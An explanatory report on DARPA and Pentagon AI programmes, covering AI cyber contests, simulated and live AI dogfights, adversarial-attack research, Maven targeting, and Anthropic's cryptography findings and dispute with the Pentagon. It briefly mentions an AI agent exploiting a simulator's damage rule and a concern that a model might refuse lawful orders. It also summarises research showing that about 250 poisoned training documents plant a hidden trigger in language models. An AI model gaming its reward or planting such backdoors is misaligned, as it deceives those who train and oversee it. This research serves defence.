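The finalists spent $359,000 on computing and language models in the final, or about $152 per success, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. A success could be a proof, a patch, a judgement on an alert or a set of links. DARPA compares this with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But $152 per success implies about 2,360 successes, and the finalists found only 72 different flaws, planted and real, so many successes must have concerned the same flaws. A bounty usually goes only to the first person to report a flaw, so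 the better comparison is the cost per flaw, which was about $5,000. That is still cheap for a serious flaw, although it leaves out the prizes and two years of engineering.

Four of the seven finalists released their systems as free, open-source software on the day DARPA announced the results, and the other three agreed to do the same. DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for teams that built the technology into software used in critical infrastructure. Zhang and colleagues later ran experiments with OSS-CRS, a toolkit that contains a component of the winning system. There is less public evidence that ordinary software maintainers use the systems every day. Free release helps defenders everywhere, but attackers can also use the parts that find flaws, and rivals can download the tools too, so any surprise will not last long.

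### What planted flaws can and cannot show

Nobody knows how many flaws ordinary software contains, so nobody can say what share of them a tool has missed. Planting the flaws solves this problem, lets organisers give every team the same task, and reduces the risk that a model has already seen the answers. In this contest, people wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones.

The flaws' resemblance to old ones is also a limitation, since a system could do well on familiar kinds and miss a new kind. The organisers also made the search easier by supplying test programs that fed inputs to the parts of the code containing the flaws. A maintainer who wanted to use one of the systems on another program might have to write such test programs first.

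The 86% figure counts every flaw that at least one of the seven systems found, so a single system would probably find fewer. The scores also may not show which system has the best methods. Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems stopped working partway through the final, and much of Team Atlanta's lead came afterwards. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before penalties but finished 8.7 points behind, which cost it $1.5 million.

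Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the tasks were by trying basic methods on them in ideal conditions. Fuzzing, which bombards a program with unusual inputs until something goes wrong, found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. Given an input that triggered each flaw, Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, correctly patched 33 of the 63. The researchers concluded that a system which applied such basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three. The contest therefore rewarded dependable engineering at least as much as the new ideas that an agency seeking breakthroughs wants.

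Claude Code's attempts cost about $120 in total. Two reviewers then had to spend two person-weeks checking its patches and another agent's by hand. Some patches passed every automatic test but were still wrong. A volunteer maintainer would have to do the same work unpaid, and would probably find a tool that was wrong half the time much less acceptable than it was in the contest.

### AI Forge

DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian research, announced the AI Forge programme on 1 June 2026. They developed it with CAISI, the government's testing centre for AI models. A contest would suit few of the problems in the programme, because researchers do not yet agree on how to measure success.

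The case for the programme in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) is close to Turek's, that companies neglect many of the most important AI problems for national security because solving them brings no immediate commercial return. The programme's guide for researchers, DARPA's *AI Forge*, mentions AI that makes life-or-death decisions, acts faster than people can supervise, or has to work with old government computers. It sets out 15 research challenges, five in each of three areas:

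- AI interpretability, or making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people
- AI control, or making sure that they do what people intend
- adversarial robustness, or keeping them working when someone attacks them

The claim about industry is only partly convincing. Frontier companies already do research in all three areas, and banks and hospitals also want AI they can rely on. DARPA itself expects the results to speed up industry's adoption of AI, which suggests that companies could profit from them. But some needs are specific to governments, such as an AI agent that handles files at several levels of secrecy without leaking information between them. Companies may also decline to fund research that would help them all equally, because their competitors would benefit without paying.

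Eight frontier companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies helped choose the 15 challenges at a workshop in January 2026. DARPA wants the companies to join universities and government in a forum that guides the research, and to provide models, computing power and expertise. In return, it offers them credibility in national security work and a chance to shape how others will verify AI systems. The companies know better than anyone what their models cannot do, but they also have an interest in steering public money towards questions whose answers they can use and away from findings that would embarrass them. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the forum's website, lists 13 government sponsors and well over 100 universities as participants, but no companies.

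Universities receive the money for projects of up to a year. DARPA's *Request for Information* (2026) gives a range of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher". GovSignals reports a ceiling of $1.5 million in the first round, plus computing power and access to models. Teams must share their results with the forum, preferably as open-source software, and DARPA told universities that could not accept this not to take part.

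A university that joins the forum may submit one five-page proposal per round, on one challenge. Riverside Research, a non-profit organisation, collects the proposals, and a governing council invites the best teams to present at a "pitch day". After the council chooses the winners, Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university. Twelve months later, the teams demonstrate their results to the council. The lead researcher must be an American citizen or permanent resident. Other foreigners may work on a project if the government approves them.

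This is easier for newcomers to join than most defence research, since a university needs no existing federal contract, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*. Limiting each university to one proposal helps small universities, because a large one with a dozen strong AI groups gets no more chances than they do. It also means that university administrators do part of the selection, and DARPA never sees their choices. Researchers had to go through their universities even to describe their abilities to DARPA in June. The University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* shows the university's research office gathering material from across the campus for a single reply.

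DARPA received nearly 130 replies. If that many universities each sent a proposal and DARPA funded ten, about 8% would succeed, and the rest would have spent weeks on unpaid work. They could still revise their proposals and try again in a later round.

DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards yet. In August 2026 GovSignals listed no active projects. The first round has since closed, with a deadline of 24 August according to the grants database Granted AI. For the second round, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges instead of 15 and adds a fourth area, AI assurance, which concerns how to justify trusting a system for a particular mission. DARPA had promised to revisit the challenges every six months. That makes sense in a field that changes so fast, but a university team's subject may be dropped from the list before the team finishes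 its first project.

### Military money in universities

The Pentagon has paid for AI research in American universities since the 1960s, and people have objected to the arrangement for almost as long.

One objection is that universities come to depend on a funder with its own priorities. DARPA told the Senate Armed Services Committee that its spending on computer science in universities had fallen from $214 million in 2001 to $123 million in 2004, as John Markoff reported in The New York Times in 2005. The agency's total spending on computer science had risen slightly over the same period, so the money had gone to recipients outside universities. A department that has used such grants to hire staff and admit doctoral students cannot easily replace the funding. One-year projects make this worse because a doctorate takes about five years.

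Defenders reply that any funder can change its mind, including companies and civilian agencies, and that the remedy is to have several. AI Forge has two government funders, which helps a little. But if both pay for the same list of challenges, a researcher whose subject isn't on it gains nothing from the second funder.

Military money may also change what scientists study, even if nobody orders them to. In 1987 the historian Paul Forman argued that defence funding after the Second World War had drawn American physicists towards techniques and devices that the armed forces could use. Daniel Kevles, another historian, replied three years later that physics has no natural course from which money could have diverted it. Kevles has a point, since nobody can observe what physicists would have done with other funding. Even without knowing that, a university can tell whether half its laboratory is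 working on one sponsor's problems.

How much military funding narrows research depends a good deal on the terms. In the 1960s Licklider's office at ARPA gave a few universities large grants with wide freedom, and much of that work proved useful far outside the armed forces. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from funding research that lacked a direct or apparent connection to a specific military function. Congress soon softened the wording, but the episode shows that an agency can keep its promise of freedom only while it has political support. AI Forge falls somewhere between these two approaches. Its challenges are broad and its results are open, but the council that chooses its projects has a strong interest in military uses.

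Better terms cannot meet the objection from conscience. Some researchers do not want to help armed forces kill people, and some object to particular wars or governments. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Carnegie Mellon University for Toronto in 1987, partly because he did not want to take Pentagon money. In 2012 he and two students in Toronto built the image-recognition system that persuaded much of the field to adopt neural networks. The United States still benefited from the work, because Google bought their company the next year. But an agency that relies on military grants may not reach every researcher it needs.

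A common reply is that nobody has to apply, but a doctoral student whose supervisor has accepted the grant has less choice than a tenured professor. Universities could address this part of the objection by guaranteeing students other work and other funding.

Supporters of AI Forge also argue that its research makes AI safer. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a website popular with AI safety researchers, welcomes the programme as a way to bring alignment research, or work on making AI systems act as people intend, into government and military use. If armed forces are going to use AI anyway, more reliable systems should make fewer fatal mistakes. But unreliability is also one of the main reasons for commanders to keep AI away from weapons, so research that reduces it could lead to more armed AI as well as safer AI. Researchers therefore have good reason to take part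 if they think the armed forces will go ahead regardless, but to refuse if they think doubts about reliability are holding the armed forces back.

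## Testing the results and bringing them into service

DARPA usually divides a programme into phases of a year or two, each with goals for the teams to meet. A useful goal is specific enough that a team can clearly fail it, such as "win 15 of 20 simulated fights against this opponent". A goal like "make pilots more aware of threats" is too vague to justify stopping the work. After each phase the programme manager can fund the next one, drop the weaker teams or recommend ending the programme. Dropping teams or ending a programme frees money for better ideas.

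Researchers have an interest in their own work passing its tests, so DARPA often pays a separate organisation to run them. It hired the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) for the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest in 2019 and 2020 to build AI that could fly a fighter in close combat. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), written by APL staff, describes how APL built the simulator and a ladder of computer-controlled opponents. The easiest flew straight and level, harder ones followed scripted tactics, and the hardest had trained against earlier versions of itself. APL tested the eight teams every few months, so DARPA could see who was improving long before the final.

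Only the top four teams reached the last day. EpiSci was eliminated before then, but it flew its software on a real fighter two years later. DARPA was probably wise not to treat the ranking as final, because a simulator contest rewards skill in the simulator, which may not carry over to real aircraft.

Sometimes the reason for a programme disappears before the engineers finish. In 2025 DARPA ended its work on a nuclear-powered rocket for use in space, and its deputy director, Rob McHenry, said falling launch costs had weakened the case for it. A manager who checks only whether teams have met their technical goals would miss such a change.

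### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

In the AlphaDogfight final in August 2020, an AI agent from Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. Heron's agent then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, who wore a virtual-reality headset.

The simulator modelled the F-16's flight accurately but left out much of what makes combat difficult. According to Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed's agent, the software received the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, without any sensor errors. Nobody fired a gun, even a simulated one. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a distance d of 500 to 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

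(3,000 − d) / 2,500,

so it rose from nothing at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet. Heron's agent was extremely good at exploiting this rule. It won mostly with quick, accurate attacks as the two aircraft approached each other head-on, which pilots' training rules normally forbid because of the danger of collision. The Washington Times (2024) noted that the agent had not yet been trained to follow such rules.

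Five fights are also a small sample. If the AI and the pilot had been evenly matched, the AI would have won all five about 3% of the time (0.5^5). The AI was therefore probably better under these conditions, but it is unclear by how much. An agent that won only 55% of its fights would still win all five about 5% of the time. In the last fight Banger changed his tactics and survived longer, so he might have done better with more practice. However, Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0, so the result did not depend on one team's design.

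DARPA had planned to try the software on small drones next. It skipped that phase, saving a year or more, because it could use the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022 AI agents flew the X-62A against simulated opponents, using simulated weapons, with a safety pilot aboard. The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the larger programme for which AlphaDogfight had been preparation. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulations. One of the four agents came from APL, which also helped evaluate the others, so the testing was less independent than in 2020.

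In September 2023 the AI-controlled X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). Officials did not disclose who won. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that December that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", which leaves open how it would do in a different test.

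The AI still had an unrealistic advantage. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Air Force test pilot Gregory Search explains that the X-62A did not have to find its opponent with sensors, because the opponent transmitted the necessary data. He adds that the data amounted to fewer than 100 numbers, while real sensors can produce megabits per second. Radar can give ambiguous readings, infrared cameras can lose a target against the sky, and warning receivers can report threats that do not exist.

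The safety results also need careful reading. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes a member of the team as saying that the AI never violated the training rules during the campaign, which comprised 21 flights. If the chance of a violation on each flight is q, the chance of 21 clean flights is

(1 − q)^21.

This is still about 5% when q is 13%, so 21 clean flights cannot rule out a violation rate of about one flight in eight. To show with the same confidence that violations happen on fewer than one flight in 1,000, the testers would need about 3,000 clean flights in a row with unchanged software. In these tests the engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of code. This was a good way to improve the software, but it meant that no single version flew 21 times. Colonel James Valpiani, who ran the Air Force Test Pilot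 School, acknowledged that there was no civil or military procedure for certifying machine learning in systems that keep an aircraft flying.

### Real sensors and longer distances

Later tests removed some of the artificial conditions. In 2025 students at the Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed's advanced projects division, to test an AI agent that manoeuvred the X-62A to evade surface-to-air missiles. The aircraft really dived and banked, but the missile warning was simulated, according to Defense One (2026). The tests did not show whether the AI would recognise a real missile or mistake a false alarm for a real one.

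In April 2026 an AI agent used a live infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards another aircraft. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* identifies the target as a T-38 training jet. An intercept is only the first stage of a fight, and the aircraft did not yet have its planned radar. The published count also omits the number of attempts, so a success rate cannot be calculated from it.

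DARPA's current programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), focuses on combat beyond visual range, in which pilots rely on sensors to find the enemy and fire missiles from many miles away. DARPA's *AIR* lists problems that earlier researchers had avoided, including imperfect sensors, larger battles, changing conditions and deception. The agency has invested more than $132 million in the programme.

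In July 2026 an AIR agent flew an ordinary F-16 fitted with a conversion kit called VENOM. A pilot took off, handed control to the agent and took it back to land. The kit doesn't require changes to the jet's core software, so it is much easier to use on other aircraft than anything built for the one-of-a-kind X-62A. The first flight tested the kit more than the AI's ability to fight. Aerospace America reports that the agents will begin with dogfights, then move to one-against-one fights at increasing distances, followed by two against two and four against four. They will have the same sensors and the same incomplete information as human pilots, though the missiles will still be simulated. Valpiani, by then AIR's programme manager, said in DARPA (2026) that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far anyone can trust it. He left DARPA that month, as the tests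 that might answer those questions were beginning.

By September 2026 mock dogfights within visual range had become routine, and combat at longer distances was the next challenge, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (2026). The Air Force had already flown two piloted fighters and two XQ-58 drones in a two-against-two exercise beyond visual range at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, mainly to assess the pilots' workload. Teamwork is another difficulty. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) observes that research on larger formations still rewards each agent individually during training, so the reward carries no information about the agent's ally.

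The Air Force has not waited for these tests. In June 2026 it ordered production of two drones, the FQ-42 and FQ-44, for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, and it plans to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. In July an FQ-44 prototype fired a live air-to-air missile, and in October an F-22 pilot directed an FQ-44 in flight, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026). DARPA plans to pass AIR's agents to the CCA programme later. Buying the drones first is less risky because the Air Force designed them to run software from several companies. In February, one of them switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's during a single flight. But if AIR finds that the AI needs a better sensor or more computing power, new software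 won't fix the drones already built.

### How a military's own AI can surprise it

Machine learning works best on situations that resemble its training data, and an enemy has a strong incentive to create different ones. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told the writer Paul Scharre about a system that engineers had trained to detect people by having Marines walk around it for several days. The engineers then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. A human guard would have noticed the two Marines giggling under the box, but the training data contained nothing like them.

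An adversary can also tamper with a system's training data or with what it sees, as with the sticker that makes a machine mistake a tank for a school bus. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a hidden fault in language models of very different sizes. The fault was a harmless one that made the model produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase. The number of documents needed hardly grew with the size of the model, so a larger training set does little to reduce the danger.

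DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception programme (GARD) began in 2019, when researchers had good reason to distrust existing defences. The year before, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had examined nine newly published defences for image recognition and defeated six completely and one partly. GARD aimed to explain why such attacks work, find defences against many kinds of attack at once, and build a shared testbed where researchers could try to break one another's work. The testbed may be its most useful product, because surviving only its inventor's attacks is weak evidence that a defence works.

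Researchers at MITRE, a participating non-profit organisation, took more than 1,000 photographs in public places of printed patches designed to fool object detectors. They found that distance, angle and lighting often spoiled the effect, though some patches still worked. Software could often flag the patches as unusual objects. This is moderately reassuring for a commander, but a careful enemy could design patches that look ordinary. GARD gave its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

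A later programme, AI Quantified (AIQ), looks for mathematical ways to guarantee what an AI system can and cannot do, starting with single problems and moving on to whole classes. If it succeeds, testers could replace some of those 3,000 flights with a proof. Any such guarantee would rest on assumptions about the conditions the system will meet, and an enemy would attack those assumptions.

GARD worked mostly in laboratories, whereas a programme called SABER works in the field. DARPA's *SABER*, a call for proposals, asks for tools with which a red team can attack AI-enabled ground and air systems during operational tests. Field tests matter because an attack that works in a laboratory may fail against a moving vehicle, and a system that resists one kind of attack may fail when that attack is combined with jamming and hacking. The Pentagon will probably keep many of the findings secret, since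 a list of successful attacks on its own weapons would be very useful to an enemy. As a result, companies that build similar systems may repeat the same mistakes.

### Which DARPA results the armed forces adopt

In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied what happens to DARPA's technology after a programme ends. DARPA had completed about 150 programmes in the previous five fiscal years, but it had recorded their outcomes so inconsistently that GAO could not work out how many had produced technology that the armed forces or companies adopted.

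GAO studied ten programmes and found four factors that helped bring their results into use. The most important were demand from the armed forces or the market, and a link to a field of lasting interest to DARPA. It also helped if researchers worked closely with likely users and met clearly defined technical goals. GAO recommended that DARPA regularly review each programme's plan for uptake and train its managers better in this work. Ten cases are too few to show how much each factor matters, and demand is easier to recognise after a product has been bought than before.

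AI air combat fits the pattern well. The Air Force wanted cheaper aircraft in large numbers, DARPA followed its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme with Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), and the Test Pilot School took part from early on. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said ACE's success contributed to his decision to go ahead with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme.

Even with willing users, it is hard to field a tested technology, which means putting it into the hands of operating forces with the training and support it needs. Major Trent McMullen, who helps run the drone tests at Eglin, said that connecting AI agents to old hardware and data links, and meeting requirements written without autonomy in mind, had been harder than creating the agents. More encouragingly, Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness*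 (2026) also reports that Anduril trained maintainers and operators for its drone within a week.

Somebody also has to decide how much risk to accept. Colonel Alec Spencer, whose office approves weapons for Air Force aircraft, wants his engineers to offer an 80% solution when the need is urgent, instead of the 99.9% they used to aim for. They must describe the remaining risk, and he accepts it on the Air Force's behalf. This is sensible when delay would also lead to deaths. It works less well for machine learning, because engineers can describe only the risks they know about.

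In 2023 GAO found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI, although the armed forces were already acquiring it for many weapons.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon's best-known AI system in service began outside DARPA. In 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary, set up a small team called Project Maven to identify objects in drone video, which analysts had far too little time to watch. The project later grew into Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders follow a battle and choose targets. Project Maven began with a task that users badly wanted done, the factor GAO found so important.

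Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that it generated and ranked about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes over 38 days. These numbers show that the armed forces can use Maven on a large scale, but not how many targets were correct, how often staff rejected the software's suggestions, or whether officers had time to check them.

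In 2026 Pentagon leaders ordered the office in charge of Maven to turn it into a programme of record, which has its own place in the Pentagon's long-term budget, formal requirements and a responsible manager. Users can then expect money for training and repairs after the enthusiasm of the first few years has passed. The drawback is that formal requirements change more slowly than the models inside Maven, which change every few months.

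The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. By May the Pentagon had cleared eight companies to provide AI on its most secret networks, up from one. If each company released a new model every two months, testers would have to evaluate four a month. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon has not added enough staff or test facilities to do this testing. They also report that it missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and gave no account of their progress.

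In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs Maven, became the Super Intelligence Office. The new name does not reflect more advanced technology, and the office's head, Cameron Stanley, said existing programmes would continue uninterrupted. But its redesigned website lists only two officials. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November spokespeople would not say who was in charge of Maven. An anonymous source told Vincent that the director whose appointment had been reported in August had already left the post. If so, a unit that finds a dangerous fault in Maven may struggle to find anyone with the authority to fix it.

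### Warning signs

Several signs suggest that a successful demonstration will not become a usable capability:

- No armed service has set aside money for the year after the research ends. Praise from generals costs nothing, so a line in a budget is much better evidence of demand.
- The published results count flights, targets or lines of code, but not failures.
- The system has faced only opponents that its developers chose, and nobody has paid a red team to beat it.
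- It receives information that it would not have in combat, such as the enemy's exact position.
- It works only on a special test vehicle, or only when its engineers are there to adjust it.
- Nobody has decided who may certify it, or what evidence they would need.
- The users' existing radios, data links and computers cannot support it.
- Deadlines pass without explanation, or officials cannot say who is responsible.

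AlphaDogfight had at least three of these problems in 2020, and it still led to useful flight tests. Most of the problems are normal in an early demonstration. They become worrying when a programme's managers ask for production money without a schedule for fixing them.

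## Keeping a lead when companies make the breakthroughs

The American government paid for the first stealth aircraft, so it knew about them from the start and could keep them secret. Private companies now build the most capable AI models, mostly with their own money and for their own customers. A company can develop a dangerous new capability before any official knows it is possible. The government then has to persuade the company to share the capability or keep it secret.

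### Two warnings from Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit flaws in almost every program the company tried it on, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access, so that they could repair their own software first. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A planner who had extended the trend would have expected this ability to exploit flaws in about November.

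Others had little time to prepare. In June, agencies of five allied governments warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems could be months away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber security. OpenAI at first limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports.

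The second warning came in July and concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme that lets a computer check who sent a message. It was a candidate for an American standard meant to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview and one Anthropic researcher found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK yet. Its designers withdrew it the next day, PostQuantum.com reported in September.

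Anyone can check such a result by running the code, as the cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). Other results are harder to check. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model found the improvement in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. An agency that receives many such warnings will need a lot of mathematicians to check which are true.

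Anthropic gave the government advance copies of both results, so their publication surprised few officials. The pace of progress is more worrying, because Anthropic says that a year earlier language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

### The cryptography dispute

Over the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The news alarmed the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American secrets, and the Trump administration asked the companies to pause. Some intelligence officials feared that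 China would steal the work.

VandeHei does not name his sources, and the NSA keeps its codebreaking secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the agency was surprised by the mathematics itself or only that companies had reached it.

Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Anthropic's cryptography research had been on hold since October and Google's since November, and that OpenAI had paused too, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). They said the NSA was also considering security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work, limits on what commercial users could do, and a right to see important findings first. On 8 December the NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" but helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating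 with AI firms* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics that should resist quantum computers. Paoletto (2026) reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight large technology companies supported the government's call.

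Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI explained part of the reason in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their best models, and they would not publish their methods. They also brought forward the upgrade of their own systems to the first half of 2027.

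The companies did not mention a pause, and they cited an argument against one by Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure, because defenders need time to respond to a discovery, but opposes slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but many cryptographers without such an interest make the same argument.

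On the other side, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide how this work is done and who sees the results. A pause also means there is no finished attack to steal, but it does not delay a foreign team that finds the attack by itself.

How much is lost by pausing depends on how far behind that team is. One of the Reuters sources noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. On that estimate, they would reach Anthropic's stopping point in about January 2027, months before Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish upgrading their own systems. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz expects a delay closer to a year, which would put the date in October 2027. In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (2026), he accepts that a pause may be worthwhile if the consequences of a break are bad enough. But he warns that defenders will not know what is about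 to break during the pause, and that the companies are still training better models, which someone could steal and use for the same work.

Restrictions on customers also have drawbacks. On 8 December Anthropic stopped all its customers from using Claude to look for new ways to break widely used cryptography. It expected the change to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model, but acknowledged that it might block some legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, a protest against such limits, the cryptographer Grubbs (2026) argues that they will hamper the engineers who have to repair weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's low estimate is not very reassuring, because cryptographers probably account for a tiny share of sessions.

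### The lesson of radar chaff

Holding back one's own research can backfire. During the Second World War, Germany stopped work on chaff, the metal strips that confuse radar. The National Academies committee recounts that Michael Handel called this an "ostrich-like irrational policy" that cost Germany the air battle over its own territory. He reasoned that science works the same way for everyone, so more than one side will develop any important weapon that can be developed.

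The British hesitated too. They had chaff ready in 1942 but did not use it until they bombed Hamburg in July 1943, because they feared that German bombers would copy it. In the meantime they kept working on chaff and on radar that would cope with it better, while the Germans stopped the research that could have prepared them for it. Goldwasser similarly distinguishes caution about disclosure from slower discovery.

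Encryption differs from wartime radar because a replacement for the weak systems already exists, and organisations can install it without learning more about the weaknesses. A short pause should therefore do less harm than the German decision did, provided that the replacement is sound, which only more research can test. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on some of the mathematical structures used in post-quantum encryption. Goldwasser judges that the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten today's systems. But a long pause would prevent American companies from making such discoveries, including more serious ones.

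### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The NSA was consulting Anthropic about cryptography while its parent department, the Pentagon, officially regarded the company as a supply-chain risk.

The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and that the government rejected any restrictions. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for those purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The two sides were therefore arguing mostly about who had the right to decide how the Pentagon used Claude.

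On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that neither man cited any legal authority. Hegseth then issued two designations under separate laws, according to Anthropic's (2026) brief to the federal appeals court in Washington. The label prevents contractors from using Anthropic's models in their work for the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk.

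Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy. The government also argued that a company that can influence its model's behaviour is a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A commander might discover during an operation that a model refuses a lawful order, and have no replacement.

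Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for expressing an opinion. In its petition to the appeals court, the company argued that the Pentagon had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. It also argued that the court had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Other suppliers have reason to worry. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, warns that the ruling widens the range of conduct that can count as a risk.

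The courts have disagreed. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California blocked one of the designations, but on 8 April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the other, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports. The appeals judges thought financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war. In August the California court ruled that the designation Lin had blocked violated free speech, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one.

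On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

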